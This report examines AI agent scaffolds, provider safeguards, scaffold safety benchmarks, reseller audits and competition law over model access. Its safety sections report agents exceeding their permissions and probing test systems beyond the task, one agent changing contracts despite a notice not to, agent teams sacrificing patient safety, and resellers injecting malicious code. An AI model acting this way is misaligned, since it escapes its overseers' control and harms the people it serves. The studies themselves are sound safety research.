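A model trained to refuse some requests keeps that training in every scaffold. The scaffold can still affect what the model refuses, because the scaffold supplies the instructions the model reads first. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated email, chat and document services. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 OpenClaw runs after it met a warning that authentication was disabled, but it carried on after the same warning in Codex.

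A provider can also run classifiers, separate programs that check requests for signs of danger. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, according to its *Safety checks*. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels gets a warning email and usually has seven days to fix the problem before OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back a reply until it has run a further check. These checks run on OpenAI's servers, so they work with any scaffold.

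Finding the person responsible is harder. When an app sends all its users' requests with one API key, OpenAI sees one customer. OpenAI therefore lets the app attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code for the individual user, so that it can block that user without blocking the others. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and it warns that the app must stop a blocked person from opening a new account. Rate limits have a similar weakness, because the provider can cap what a key uses but only the app can divide that allowance among its users.

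Identity checks work best on whoever holds the account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's usage policy, as updated on 12 November, bars the use of Claude in regions the company does not support and by organisations that people or firms in those regions control. Anthropic can check its direct customers against this rule, but it has to rely on intermediaries to check theirs. A scaffold that runs on the user's own API key avoids this problem, since Anthropic still knows who is paying.

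The provider can also keep logs. Since each request contains the whole conversation, the logs show most of what the agent was doing, and investigators can look for patterns that appear only across multiple requests. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of access to Claude Fable 5. The condition applies in any scaffold, so Anthropic should get much the same records from an OpenCode user as from a Claude Code user.

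### Safeguards on the user's machine

The provider cannot add permission prompts or a sandbox from its servers if the scaffold's maker leaves them out. Its record of what tools did may also be incomplete, because it sees only the results that the scaffold sends back. A command can change files without the change appearing in its output, and a scaffold may shorten or omit results.

| Safeguard | Does it need the scaffold's cooperation? | What changes if requests come through an intermediary |
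| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals trained into the model | No, though the scaffold's instructions affect them | Nothing, if the intermediary really supplies that model |
| Classifiers on the provider's servers | No | They still work, but may lead only to the intermediary's account |
| Rate limits | No | They cap the intermediary as a whole, not each user |
| Identity checks | No, for the account holder | The provider has to rely on the intermediary's checks |
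| Retained logs of requests and replies | No | The logs may not show which user sent what |
| Permission prompts | Yes | Nothing |
| Sandboxing | Yes | Nothing |
| Records of what tools did | Yes, for anything the scaffold does not send back | The intermediary could also alter what it passes on |

The safety case for restricting scaffolds therefore rests on permission prompts, sandboxing and tool records. These mainly protect against accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, and against prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a document or email that the agent reads. They do much less to stop a user who wants to cause harm, because that user can approve the harmful action. A provider relies mostly on its own servers to guard against deliberate misuse.

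### The same model in different scaffolds

Two studies from 2026 ran models both in their makers' own scaffolds and in OpenClaw, so they directly test whether first-party scaffolds are safer.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 ordinary work tasks for *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, in fields such as finance, healthcare and software. Most tasks involved several agents with different roles. Each task had rules about which tools and records an agent could use and what it could tell the other agents. The researchers also added plausible records that the agents had no reason to open. They logged every action and compared it with the rules afterwards, so an agent could finish its task and still score badly for breaking the rules along the way.

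| Model | Scaffold | Keeping within permissions (0 to 1) | Task completion (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Both Claude models followed their permissions better in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.4 followed them less well in Codex than in OpenClaw. Violations generally rose with the number of actions, and Liu and colleagues attribute the Codex result to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions there. All the scores are low, perhaps partly because the agents never saw the audit rules. Clearer instructions might have prevented some violations.

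Li and colleagues found smaller differences. They used 44 office tasks, including 24 in which the agent could do damage, for example by forwarding confidential files. They counted unsafe actions by comparing the services' databases before and after each run. When they added the same instructions to both scaffolds, the rates of unsafe actions in Claude Code and Codex were within three percentage points of OpenClaw's. But each combination had only about 120 safety runs, so they could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

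A small Gemini model acted unsafely in 33 percent of runs in Gemini CLI, Google's own scaffold, compared with 23 percent in OpenClaw. Li and colleagues traced the gap to Gemini CLI's "fail-open" design, which generally means that an action goes ahead when a safety check doesn't work. OpenClaw instead blocks every shell command except six by default, and any exception the user approves expires after 30 minutes.

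The added instructions included five safety rules, such as never leaking confidential information. Without them, the Gemini model's rate in Gemini CLI rose to 48 percent. Any scaffold maker could copy such rules, though they sometimes backfire. In one run in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a notice not to amend some contracts yet. It mistook the notice for a planted instruction, which the rules required it to ignore, and changed all five contracts.

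The two studies agree better on attempts to reach parts of the test system that the task did not call for. Li and colleagues counted 1,471 by GPT-5.4 in Codex and 25 in OpenClaw, while Sonnet 4.6 made 377 in OpenClaw and none in Claude Code, which matches the pattern in the table above. Anthropic therefore has some evidence that Claude is safer in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, but OpenAI could not make the same argument for Codex on these results.

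Even Anthropic's evidence concerns only one competitor. Liu and colleagues also compared systems for running teams of agents, and OpenClaw scored below those from Google and OpenAI, so a better third-party scaffold might have matched Claude Code. *HarnessSafe* (2026) covers more scaffolds and tests how agents handle stored memories, installed skills and shared files. Codex scored highest with 62.3, followed by Claude Code (58.7), OpenClaw (55.4), Gemini CLI (48.7) and OpenCode (48.4). Kimi Code, from the Chinese model maker Moonshot, came last with 43.3.

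A ranking like this isolates the scaffold's effect only if the model stays the same, so the matched comparisons are better evidence. Still, products from model makers appear at both the top and the bottom. The order also varies by risk. Codex had the lowest score on installed skills, and OpenCode had the highest when an agent delegated work to helper agents.

Scaffolds may matter more to safety as models improve. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that the choice of scaffold made more difference to stronger models than to weaker ones, which often did harm whatever the scaffold. If this continues, the safety argument for controlling scaffolds will get stronger. The model also mattered a great deal. In the Codex scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max both completed 97.2 percent of the ordinary tasks, but their rates of harm differed by 39.3 percentage points.

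All these results can go out of date quickly. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another test of agents, avoids commercial scaffolds because they change between releases, and nobody can reproduce a score after an update. A provider that approved scaffolds by testing them would have to retest its own scaffold after each update too.

### One agent or a team

The maker of a scaffold also chooses whether one agent does the whole job or several share it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to test how much this choice matters. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

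The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals, so the researchers could see which one they gave up.

Each model did the task about 30 times in each arrangement, including as a single agent and as a team of one manager and eight programmers all running on that model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

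The programmers in a team tended to stick to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but they explained the news results less well.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting them. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

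Srinivasan and colleagues ran every team on Anthropic's own Agent SDK, so their experiment does not compare first-party scaffolds with third-party ones. It shows that a developer can build an unsafe team from a provider's model and components. The remedy is a set of instructions that any scaffold maker could add, and a provider could ask for them without banning anyone's software.

### OpenAI's rule for intermediaries

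OpenAI's rule of 20 November 2026 deals with the other weak point in the table of safeguards, the company between the user and the provider. Services that let third parties reach OpenAI's models directly need its approval. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI gives model routers and AI gateways as examples. Apps that only use a model to run their own features are exempt.

OpenCode should be exempt when it runs on the user's own API key, because the user then deals with OpenAI directly. OpenCode Black, which reportedly served its subscribers through a business account, looks more like an intermediary. A coding tool that lets subscribers pick a GPT model from a menu probably counts as an ordinary app, but its maker cannot be sure because the policy does not define "directly". Some companies may already have the permission they need, since OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms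 that express permissions in existing agreements still apply.

Approved services have to meet OpenAI's safeguard standards, investigate suspected misuse, address OpenAI's concerns and coordinate enforcement. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary, takes coordination to mean that a person banned from one service should not be able to continue on another. It also reports OpenAI's explanation that its safeguards have two layers, one inside the model and one in the systems and people around it. An intermediary cannot easily remove the first layer, but it can weaken the second by putting many users behind one API key.

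In 2022 OpenAI stopped reviewing ordinary apps and relied on monitoring instead. Monitoring works less well when OpenAI cannot tell users apart, which explains why it might want approval here. A milder rule would have made safety identifiers compulsory for intermediaries. OpenAI could then block individuals, but a careless intermediary might give a blocked person a new identifier, so OpenAI would still need some way to check the intermediary.

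The duties are therefore easier to defend than OpenAI's freedom to refuse. The usage policy does not publish the standards, set a deadline for a decision or list grounds for rejection. It lets customers appeal enforcement mistakes, but only to OpenAI.

#### Limits on training substitutes

The same update expanded the wording of OpenAI's ban on using its models to train substitutes for them. OpenAI calls the change a clarification. It now states that the ban covers preparatory work, such as writing training tasks, scoring another model's answers or selecting examples, even when a customer does this work for another company and never trains a model. The ban also covers output that a customer obtained through ordinary use and later turned into training material. OpenAI still allows research, software development, and evaluating or benchmarking models within these limits.

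This matters to scaffold makers because their software can record long runs of successful work, which are valuable for training. Suppose the maker of a code editor used GPT to pick out the best runs, then trained a coding model on them to replace GPT for its customers. That would probably break the rule unless the maker's contract made an exception. The maker could still sell the editor with GPT inside it, so the rule restricts what the maker does with its records more than how its scaffold works.

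Intermediaries handle output from many customers at once, so they could supply a rival lab with large amounts of training material. Huxiu sees the approval rule partly as a measure against copying a model's capabilities this way. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in preventing such copying, and it also says it worries that copied capabilities will lack safeguards.

### The audit of unofficial resellers

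*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what can go wrong with resale. It studies "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models in regions where the providers do not offer it. These services use their own credentials and do not disclose where they send requests. The paper identifies 17 of them, which 187 academic papers had used. Individuals ran 15 of the services without giving transparent information about their identity, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

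Zhang and colleagues tested three services in depth, with eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each. To identify the model behind each of these 24 offers, they compared its answers to a set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. Two of the three services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked like those of GLM-4, a much smaller Chinese model.

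Not every mismatch cheated the customer, since two of the services sold a "Gemini 2.0 Flash" that looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Errors in the method can explain only a few of the mismatches. In a controlled test, the method wrongly flagged honest services 3 percent of the time, and at that rate 24 checks would produce about one false alarm.

All three services appeared to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84 percent through Google's own API. The researchers could not establish why.

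The resellers were unpredictable, but they did not consistently make the models more dangerous. When the researchers used known attack methods to request harmful content, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers through the resellers than through Google, scoring about 0.67 instead of 0.90 on one test, where a higher score means more harm. On another test, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through OpenAI.

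The audit only partly supports OpenAI's rule. It gives customers a good reason to want honest intermediaries, but when a reseller secretly uses another company's model, nobody is misusing OpenAI's model. Zhang and colleagues also left out routers that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter, which are the companies most likely to apply for approval. The shadow APIs already violated the providers' ban on reselling keys, so they have little reason to apply.

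There is also evidence of more direct danger to users. Huxiu describes a second study that tested 28 paid and 400 free resellers. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal decoy cloud credentials, and one stole cryptocurrency. Coding agents are especially exposed because a scaffold may run whatever command it receives, and a dishonest intermediary can alter that command in transit. Vetting intermediaries would help if OpenAI published a list of those it had approved. Permission prompts and sandboxes would also help, even with unvetted resellers.

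### Privacy, small firms and approval by a competitor

An approved service has to know enough about its users to investigate them. Huxiu gives the example of b.ai, a reseller founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, whose users can log in with blockchain accounts and pay anonymously. Huxiu expects b.ai to make major changes or give up GPT. In response to the privacy concern, OpenAI says safety identifiers let it tell users apart without learning who they are.

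That answer is reasonable but incomplete. The intermediary may still have to hold the information OpenAI does not receive, and a permanent code lets OpenAI connect the requests one person makes through that service. OpenAI also says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so mistakes are hard to correct.

Data retention raises a more serious privacy problem for some customers. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality duties might be unable to use Fable 5 with any scaffold. Anthropic could reply that it needs to keep past requests to recognise misuse spread over many small steps. It could reduce the intrusion by limiting how long it keeps the logs and who may read them. As a safety measure, retention at least does not favour Anthropic's own scaffold.

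Small intermediaries will find the duties expensive. OpenRouter charges the same prices as the model makers and takes a 5.5 percent fee when customers add credit, according to Huxiu. That fee has to cover the whole business, including any investigations. OpenRouter reportedly serves more than five million developers, and Stripe, the payments company, announced in August that it would buy OpenRouter. A gateway with two employees doesn't have those resources, and Huxiu suggests that approval could protect the largest firms from new competitors.

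OpenAI could reply that a young company can still do large-scale harm. By early July, about two months after its launch, b.ai had more than two million users. But that supports heavier duties for services with many anonymous users. A gateway that serves a few known businesses poses less risk, and OpenAI could ask much less of it.

The hardest objection to answer is that OpenAI is judging routers, which make it easier for its customers to leave. OpenAI also loses money to resellers, some of which charge 5 to 30 percent of the official price because they use pools of stolen accounts or split subscriptions, according to Huxiu. Stopping theft is a good reason to act, but OpenAI does not need a say over honest routers to do it.

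OpenAI has reasons to approve honest intermediaries. They pay for what they use, and Huxiu argues that OpenAI prefers approval to a ban because resellers reach customers OpenAI cannot easily serve. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI has promised to base enforcement on documented conduct and risk, to act proportionately, and to reconsider a restriction if a service improves. OpenAI has not explained in detail how it will do this.

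Published standards would make the promise easier to check. OpenAI could publish most of its requirements, as the FCC did when it began registering telephone equipment, and hold back only the details that would help people avoid detection. By early December the rule had been in force for two weeks, too short a time to tell whether OpenAI gives better treatment to routers that favour its models.

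## Competition authorities and lawmakers respond, December 2025 to December 2026

No competition authority is known to have ruled on a scaffold restriction. In the nearest case, Meta finished shutting other companies' AI assistants out of its messaging app, WhatsApp, in January 2026 and kept its own there. Less than five months later, the European Commission ordered Meta to let them back in. By comparison, Enel X waited seven years for the final ruling on Android Auto.

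### Meta's ban and its fee

Businesses use WhatsApp's API to send order updates or answer customers. AI companies used the same API to let people chat with their assistants inside WhatsApp, and Meta charged them nothing for access. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity were available there, along with smaller assistants such as Luzia, from Spain.

Meta changed the terms for WhatsApp's API on 15 October 2025. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* explains that the new terms barred companies whose main offering was AI, but still let a shop use an AI system to answer its customers. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*, OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft withdrew, which left Meta AI without rival assistants on WhatsApp.

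Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first. It had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, which it suspected was illegal tying. In November it added WhatsApp's new terms to the case (AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority opens procedure for the adoption of interim measures* (2025)), and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them. A Meta spokesperson called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said AI chatbots had strained systems that Meta had not designed for them (Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025)). Brazil's authority issued a similar order in January, but Meta soon had it overturned, according to ContentGrip's *Meta starts charging for WhatsApp AI bots in Italy*.

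The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December. In February it issued formal objections covering the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) except Italy, according to SCL's *European Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion*.

Meta then replaced the ban with a fee. It began in Italy on 16 February, at €0.0572 for each reply that was not a prewritten template. A spokesperson said Meta would charge wherever it was "legally required" to admit chatbots (Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*). In March Meta offered similar terms across Europe for 12 months. The price was between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the country, according to Dataconomy. At those rates, the provider of an assistant that answered one person ten times a day would owe Meta roughly €15 to €40 a month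 for that person. By comparison, Anthropic charges $20 a month for its whole Pro plan, and many people use AI assistants for free.

The Commission sent further objections in April and extended its case to Italy. Meta offered a free month in May, according to *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (Hancock, 2026). On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access.

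### Why the Commission acted before finishing its investigation

The June order is an interim measure, a temporary order that the Commission can make during an investigation. The Commission has to show that the firm has "at first sight" broken competition law and that waiting risks serious and irreparable harm. Under its current rules, the Commission had used this power only once before, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

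The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives three findings:

1. Meta has dominated consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023.
2. Meta abused that position by refusing access to infrastructure that it had developed for other firms and previously opened to them. Its fee was in practice equivalent to the ban.
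3. The market for AI assistants is at a stage when small firms can still challenge large ones, and losing WhatsApp could do them lasting damage.

The second finding depends on Meta having granted access before withdrawing it. The law firm Steptoe explains that a first-time refusal is generally an abuse only if competitors cannot do without access, but that the threshold is lower when a firm withdraws access it has already granted. This distinction follows *Android Auto*. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* had already argued that Meta's new terms were unlawful under that judgment, because Meta clearly built its business API for other companies.

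Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said Meta had given no convincing justification and the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. She also said the order would expire in June 2029 if the Commission had not reached a final decision by then (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta had five working days to comply or could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover.

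### Meta's defence and appeal

Meta's claim about strain on its systems does not fit the ban, because the terms restricted AI by how it was used, not by how much traffic it generated. The terms allowed a large retailer's AI system to answer any number of customers but banned an assistant with a few hundred users. A fee fits the claim better, since it can pay for extra capacity, but Meta introduced one only after regulators intervened.

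Meta also complained that the order let "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint was weak in June. According to Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), the company did not resume charging all businesses for ordinary replies until 1 October, so other firms had apparently been sending the same kind of message free while AI companies paid. The complaint is stronger now. If Meta applies the October charge in Europe and the order still exempts AI assistants from it, a travel agent will pay for replies that OpenAI sends free.

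Meta's best argument is that AI companies do not need WhatsApp. ChatGPT has its own app and website. Luzia and Poke have much smaller audiences outside messaging apps, so the ban probably hurt them more. The Commission could have limited free access to small companies, which would have dealt with the complaint about large ones. But it would then have had to decide which companies counted as small in a market where they grow quickly.

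The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. It rejected the arguments about strain and need, and Meta's claim that the fee had restored meaningful access (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

Meta filed an appeal at the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. Steptoe expects Meta to argue that the matter was not urgent or that the harm was not irreparable. Meta has an encouraging precedent in the case of IMS Health, a healthcare data company. The Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health in 2001, and the court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning. Meta must comply with the order during its appeal unless the court suspends it. The main investigation continues and has no deadline.

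Steptoe also expects the final decision to depend on whether assistants genuinely cannot do without WhatsApp. That seems doubtful after *Android Auto*.

### From a messaging app to a model

The Commission's reasoning about withdrawn access would easily apply to a dominant model provider that barred a scaffold it had previously served, because model providers also built their APIs for third parties.

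Ribera objected that competitors could not afford Meta's fee. That objection resembles the European margin test, and a provider that moved third-party scaffolds from subscriptions to API prices could face it too. But Meta created its fee for companies it had just excluded, and apparently charged nobody else for the same messages. Anthropic's API prices predate the dispute and apply to every customer, so they look much less like a disguised ban.

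Dominance is harder to establish for a model than for WhatsApp. People stay on WhatsApp because their friends and family are there, whereas a programmer who prefers GPT to Claude can switch alone. Even Anthropic's estimated 54 percent share of coding in late 2025 would be a weaker basis for dominance than WhatsApp's network of users.

WhatsApp is also a route to users, while a model is an input. Losing its only model is more serious for a scaffold than losing WhatsApp is for an assistant, because the scaffold stops working until its maker connects another model, while the assistant still works and can look for users elsewhere. But the scaffold's loss is easier to repair, because several companies sell frontier models and only Meta can offer access to WhatsApp's users.

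Capacity would be a better defence for a model provider than it was for Meta. Delivering a text message takes far less computing power than running an agent for an hour. Ribera could fairly say that Meta only had to resume its earlier practice. If a court ordered Anthropic to return to its practice before April 2026, Anthropic would have to serve OpenClaw's users at a flat rate again, possibly at a loss and with less capacity for other customers.

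None of the three arguments in MLex's summary was about safety, so the decision gives little indication of how the Commission would treat a provider that says a scaffold is dangerous. The Commission moved quickly by its own standards, but an order after five months would have come too late for Windsurf, whose paying users regained Claude in about six weeks.

Meta's pricing has also created a dispute closer to the one over subscriptions. Outlook Business' *WhatsApp is launching a new pricing structure later this year* reports that Meta has billed for its own customer-service agent by the token since August. A business that uses another company's AI pays that company and, since October, also pays Meta a fee per message. Whether the outside system costs more overall depends on the rates. The Commission's order would not help the outside system's maker either way, because the order protects only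 general-purpose assistants.

### The limits of the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that the Commission has designated in advance, so the Commission does not have to prove abuse case by case. Meta is a gatekeeper, but Steptoe notes that the Commission relied on ordinary competition law because none of the DMA's duties fitted the WhatsApp ban. For example, the DMA's rule on connecting messaging services protects rival messaging apps rather than AI assistants.

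*Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, describes two ways AI can come under the DMA. A gatekeeper may build AI into a service that the DMA already covers, or an AI company may itself become a gatekeeper. The first is already happening, and the Commission has opened a proceeding to make Google give other companies' AI services the same access to Android features as its own. The second is unlikely for now, because an independent AI application does not clearly fit any of the services the law lists. The Commission could try to stretch an existing category, such as virtual assistants, to cover one, but Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May 2026 that it had recently decided not to extend the DMA to generative AI services.

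The DMA can help a rival assistant get onto an Android phone, but it probably gives OpenCode no right to use Claude. The law does not clearly cover Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies scaffold makers depend on most.

Other authorities have mostly studied the market. France's competition authority held a public consultation on AI assistants that asked about partnerships, integration into existing services and whether the law was adequate, as ICLE's response shows. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that a few firms might come to control the market for models. The FTC found that a large cloud company had pushed a startup down the queue for chips to serve its partner, a model maker, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. Neither the FTC nor the British authority is known to have brought a case over access to a model.

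### The Vanderbilt draft, clause by clause

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to fill this gap with a neutrality rule. They compare it to the rules that stop broadband companies from favouring some websites over others. Their January 2026 paper includes a draft statute as a starting point for legislators.

| Clause | What the draft requires |
| --- | --- |
| General ban | No unjust or unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, rate limits, reliability or model versions |
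| Affiliates | The general ban also covers customers that the provider owns, invests in or works with as a partner |
| Bundling | No bundle of a model with a product that is not needed to provide the model |
| Scarce capacity | No priority for affiliates when computing power is short |
| Switching | No fees for changing models or using several at once |
| Customers' information | No use of private business information from a customer's app to compete with that app |
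| Conditions on access | No making access depend on any of the specific practices above |
| Publication | Public policies on refusing service, all prices and discounts, and all rules on quality and priority |
| Exceptions | Foreign adversaries and sanctioned entities, compliance with other laws, and security |

The draft applies to anyone who offers a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model), regardless of market share. A scaffold maker would not have to define a market or prove dominance, the weakest parts of most antitrust claims against model providers. The drawback is that a new lab with ten customers would have the same duties as Anthropic, including publishing its trial discounts. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open whether the FTC, the FCC or a new regulator would enforce the rules, and whether states and injured companies could sue.

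Much depends on the phrase "similarly situated", which the draft does not define. Suppose two people each pay Anthropic $200 a month, and one uses Claude Code while the other uses OpenCode. They bought the same plan, so a rule that cuts off only the OpenCode user looks like discrimination. Anthropic would answer that OpenCode users consume more, and the case would depend on its usage records. Anthropic could safely limit everyone who runs agents all night, or sell heavy users a more expensive plan, since the draft allows different service levels at different prices.

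Ramzanali and Rajan believe the general ban would also have protected Windsurf. They are probably right, because Anthropic kept serving similar coding tools and objected to Windsurf's expected owner.

The bundling clause goes too far as written. Unlike the general ban, it has no reasonableness test. Other scaffolds can use Claude, so Claude Code is not needed to provide it, and the clause could prohibit any subscription that includes both. It might even prohibit selling ChatGPT as a finished app. A narrower rule, like the European remedy against Microsoft, would let a provider keep its bundle as long as it also sold the model separately.

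The capacity clause seems aimed at decisions like Anthropic's restriction of OpenClaw in April. But it prohibits favouring an affiliated "person", which normally means an individual or a company, and Claude Code is Anthropic's own product. Anthropic could argue that the people who benefited were ordinary subscribers with no affiliation to the company, and a scaffold maker would then have to rely on the general ban.

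The publication duties are the easiest part to defend. OpenAI would have to publish its grounds for refusing an intermediary, and Anthropic would have to put its informal permission for OpenClaw in writing or withdraw it. Both companies could still refuse anyone they had proper grounds to refuse. However, publishing detailed rules on how a provider detects abuse could help people evade them.

#### Would the security exception cover a scaffold restriction?

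The paper says the rule should make exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, but the draft clause does not quite do this. Under the clause, nothing in the section requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", among other things. Read literally, this means that a provider does not have to protect anyone. Ramzanali and Rajan presumably intended to let providers discriminate in order to protect people, but the clause does not give that permission.

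Even on the intended reading, the result depends on the restriction. Blocking OpenCode's false labels would qualify, because the labels were deceptive. It is less clear that a provider could exclude an honest scaffold with a poor sandbox. Nobody is acting maliciously there, so the provider would have to rely on the part of the clause about preventing security incidents. That part does not specify how likely an incident must be, whose security counts, or whether the provider must try a milder measure first. A provider could cite it against nearly every scaffold other than its own, since any of them might cause an incident.

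A well-founded safety measure might not need the exception, because the general ban covers only unreasonable discrimination. But the bundling clause is not limited to unreasonable conduct, so a provider that sold a dangerous model only inside its own supervised scaffold would depend entirely on the exception, which is incorrectly worded as drafted.

### Is it too early for a rule?

Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that Congress and the states should act now. They compare models to railways, telegraphs and telephones, whose owners had to serve customers on equal terms. Besides Windsurf, they point to SpaceX, which had bought xAI and seemed likely to buy Cursor. Common ownership would give Cursor a reason to favour xAI's model and xAI a reason to favour Cursor over other coding tools.

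ICLE, by contrast, opposes early rules for AI markets. It accepts that firms can abuse their power, but thinks existing competition law is flexible enough to deal with such abuse. It argues that regulators who act early have to predict which firms will stay powerful, and may discourage experiments in how companies design and combine products. ICLE also sees reasons to expect continued competition between models: a model does not become much more useful to one person because others use it, different models suit different tasks, and new firms keep raising large sums. OpenAI and Anthropic grew while competing with much richer companies.

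The point about network effects is sound, and it is a reason not to treat Claude like WhatsApp. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence, because it shows that Google and Meta could not keep newcomers out of AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are the established suppliers in the scaffold dispute. New model makers will help scaffold makers only if their models are good enough for demanding coding work. Competition over several years also does not help a company that has five days to replace its supplier.

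ICLE's warning applies most strongly to the bundling clause, which would ban products that many people like before anyone has shown that they do harm. It applies much less to the publication duties, which do not restrict product design and would give authorities better evidence about whether stronger rules are needed.

### Laws that reward control

Neutrality rules would push providers to open their models to more scaffolds, but safety and liability laws give them reasons to restrict access. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from how a model is used, and to report serious incidents. The Commission can fine providers that don't comply. A provider with these duties would want to know what its model does on users' machines, which is easier to find out when the model runs in the provider's own scaffold.

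Liability adds to the pressure on providers. The AI LEAD Act, a US bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for harm from a defective design or a missing warning, much as they can sue a carmaker. Under the bill, a company that deploys somebody else's AI system can become liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system. It is unclear whether connecting a model to a new scaffold would count as a substantial modification. If the bill passed, then until courts settled that question, a provider could expect to share the blame for accidents in scaffolds it had never seen.

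Europe's new product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, may have a similar effect. They treat software as a product but exempt free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity. If a volunteer's scaffold let an agent destroy someone's family photographs, the victim might be able to sue only the company that supplied the model.

These laws give providers an understandable reason to want control over scaffolds, but they do not require any provider to ban third-party ones. The AI Act addresses the risk itself, and the evidence from 2026 does not show that first-party scaffolds are consistently safer. A provider that restricted its model to its own scaffold would also become responsible for both the model and the scaffold, so it could no longer blame an accident on someone else's software.

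Approving scaffolds also carries a legal risk. If an approved scaffold caused harm, the victim could argue that the provider had vouched for it. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer to admit everyone on standard terms or admit nobody. That would be unfortunate, because courts accepted individual review when Jerrold and Apple used it. A liability law could reduce the problem by protecting a provider that had tested a scaffold with reasonable care.

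The Vanderbilt draft has an exception for legal compliance, under which a provider never has to obstruct "good faith compliance" with another law. A provider could invoke the exception by saying that it excluded a scaffold to meet its duty to reduce risk under the AI Act. Since that duty is broad and does not mention scaffolds, a provider could present almost any exclusion as compliance, and a regulator would still have to decide whether the risk was the real reason.

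## How a regulator could tell safety from pretext

A provider that wants to exclude a scaffold can nearly always name a real risk, such as agents making mistakes, computing capacity running short, or competitors copying its models. A regulator therefore learns little from the stated reason alone and has to compare it with what the provider did. The provider holds most of the records, so the rules on who must produce evidence can decide the case.

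### Who has to prove what

In an American case under the rule of reason, the burden of proof shifts between the plaintiff and the defendant. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the first three steps below in its 2018 American Express decision, and the Ninth Circuit added the fourth in *Epic v. Apple*.

1. The claimant proves that the restriction substantially harms competition.
2. The provider shows that the restriction also benefits competition.
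3. The claimant shows that a less restrictive measure would bring the same benefit.
4. If the claimant cannot show this, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

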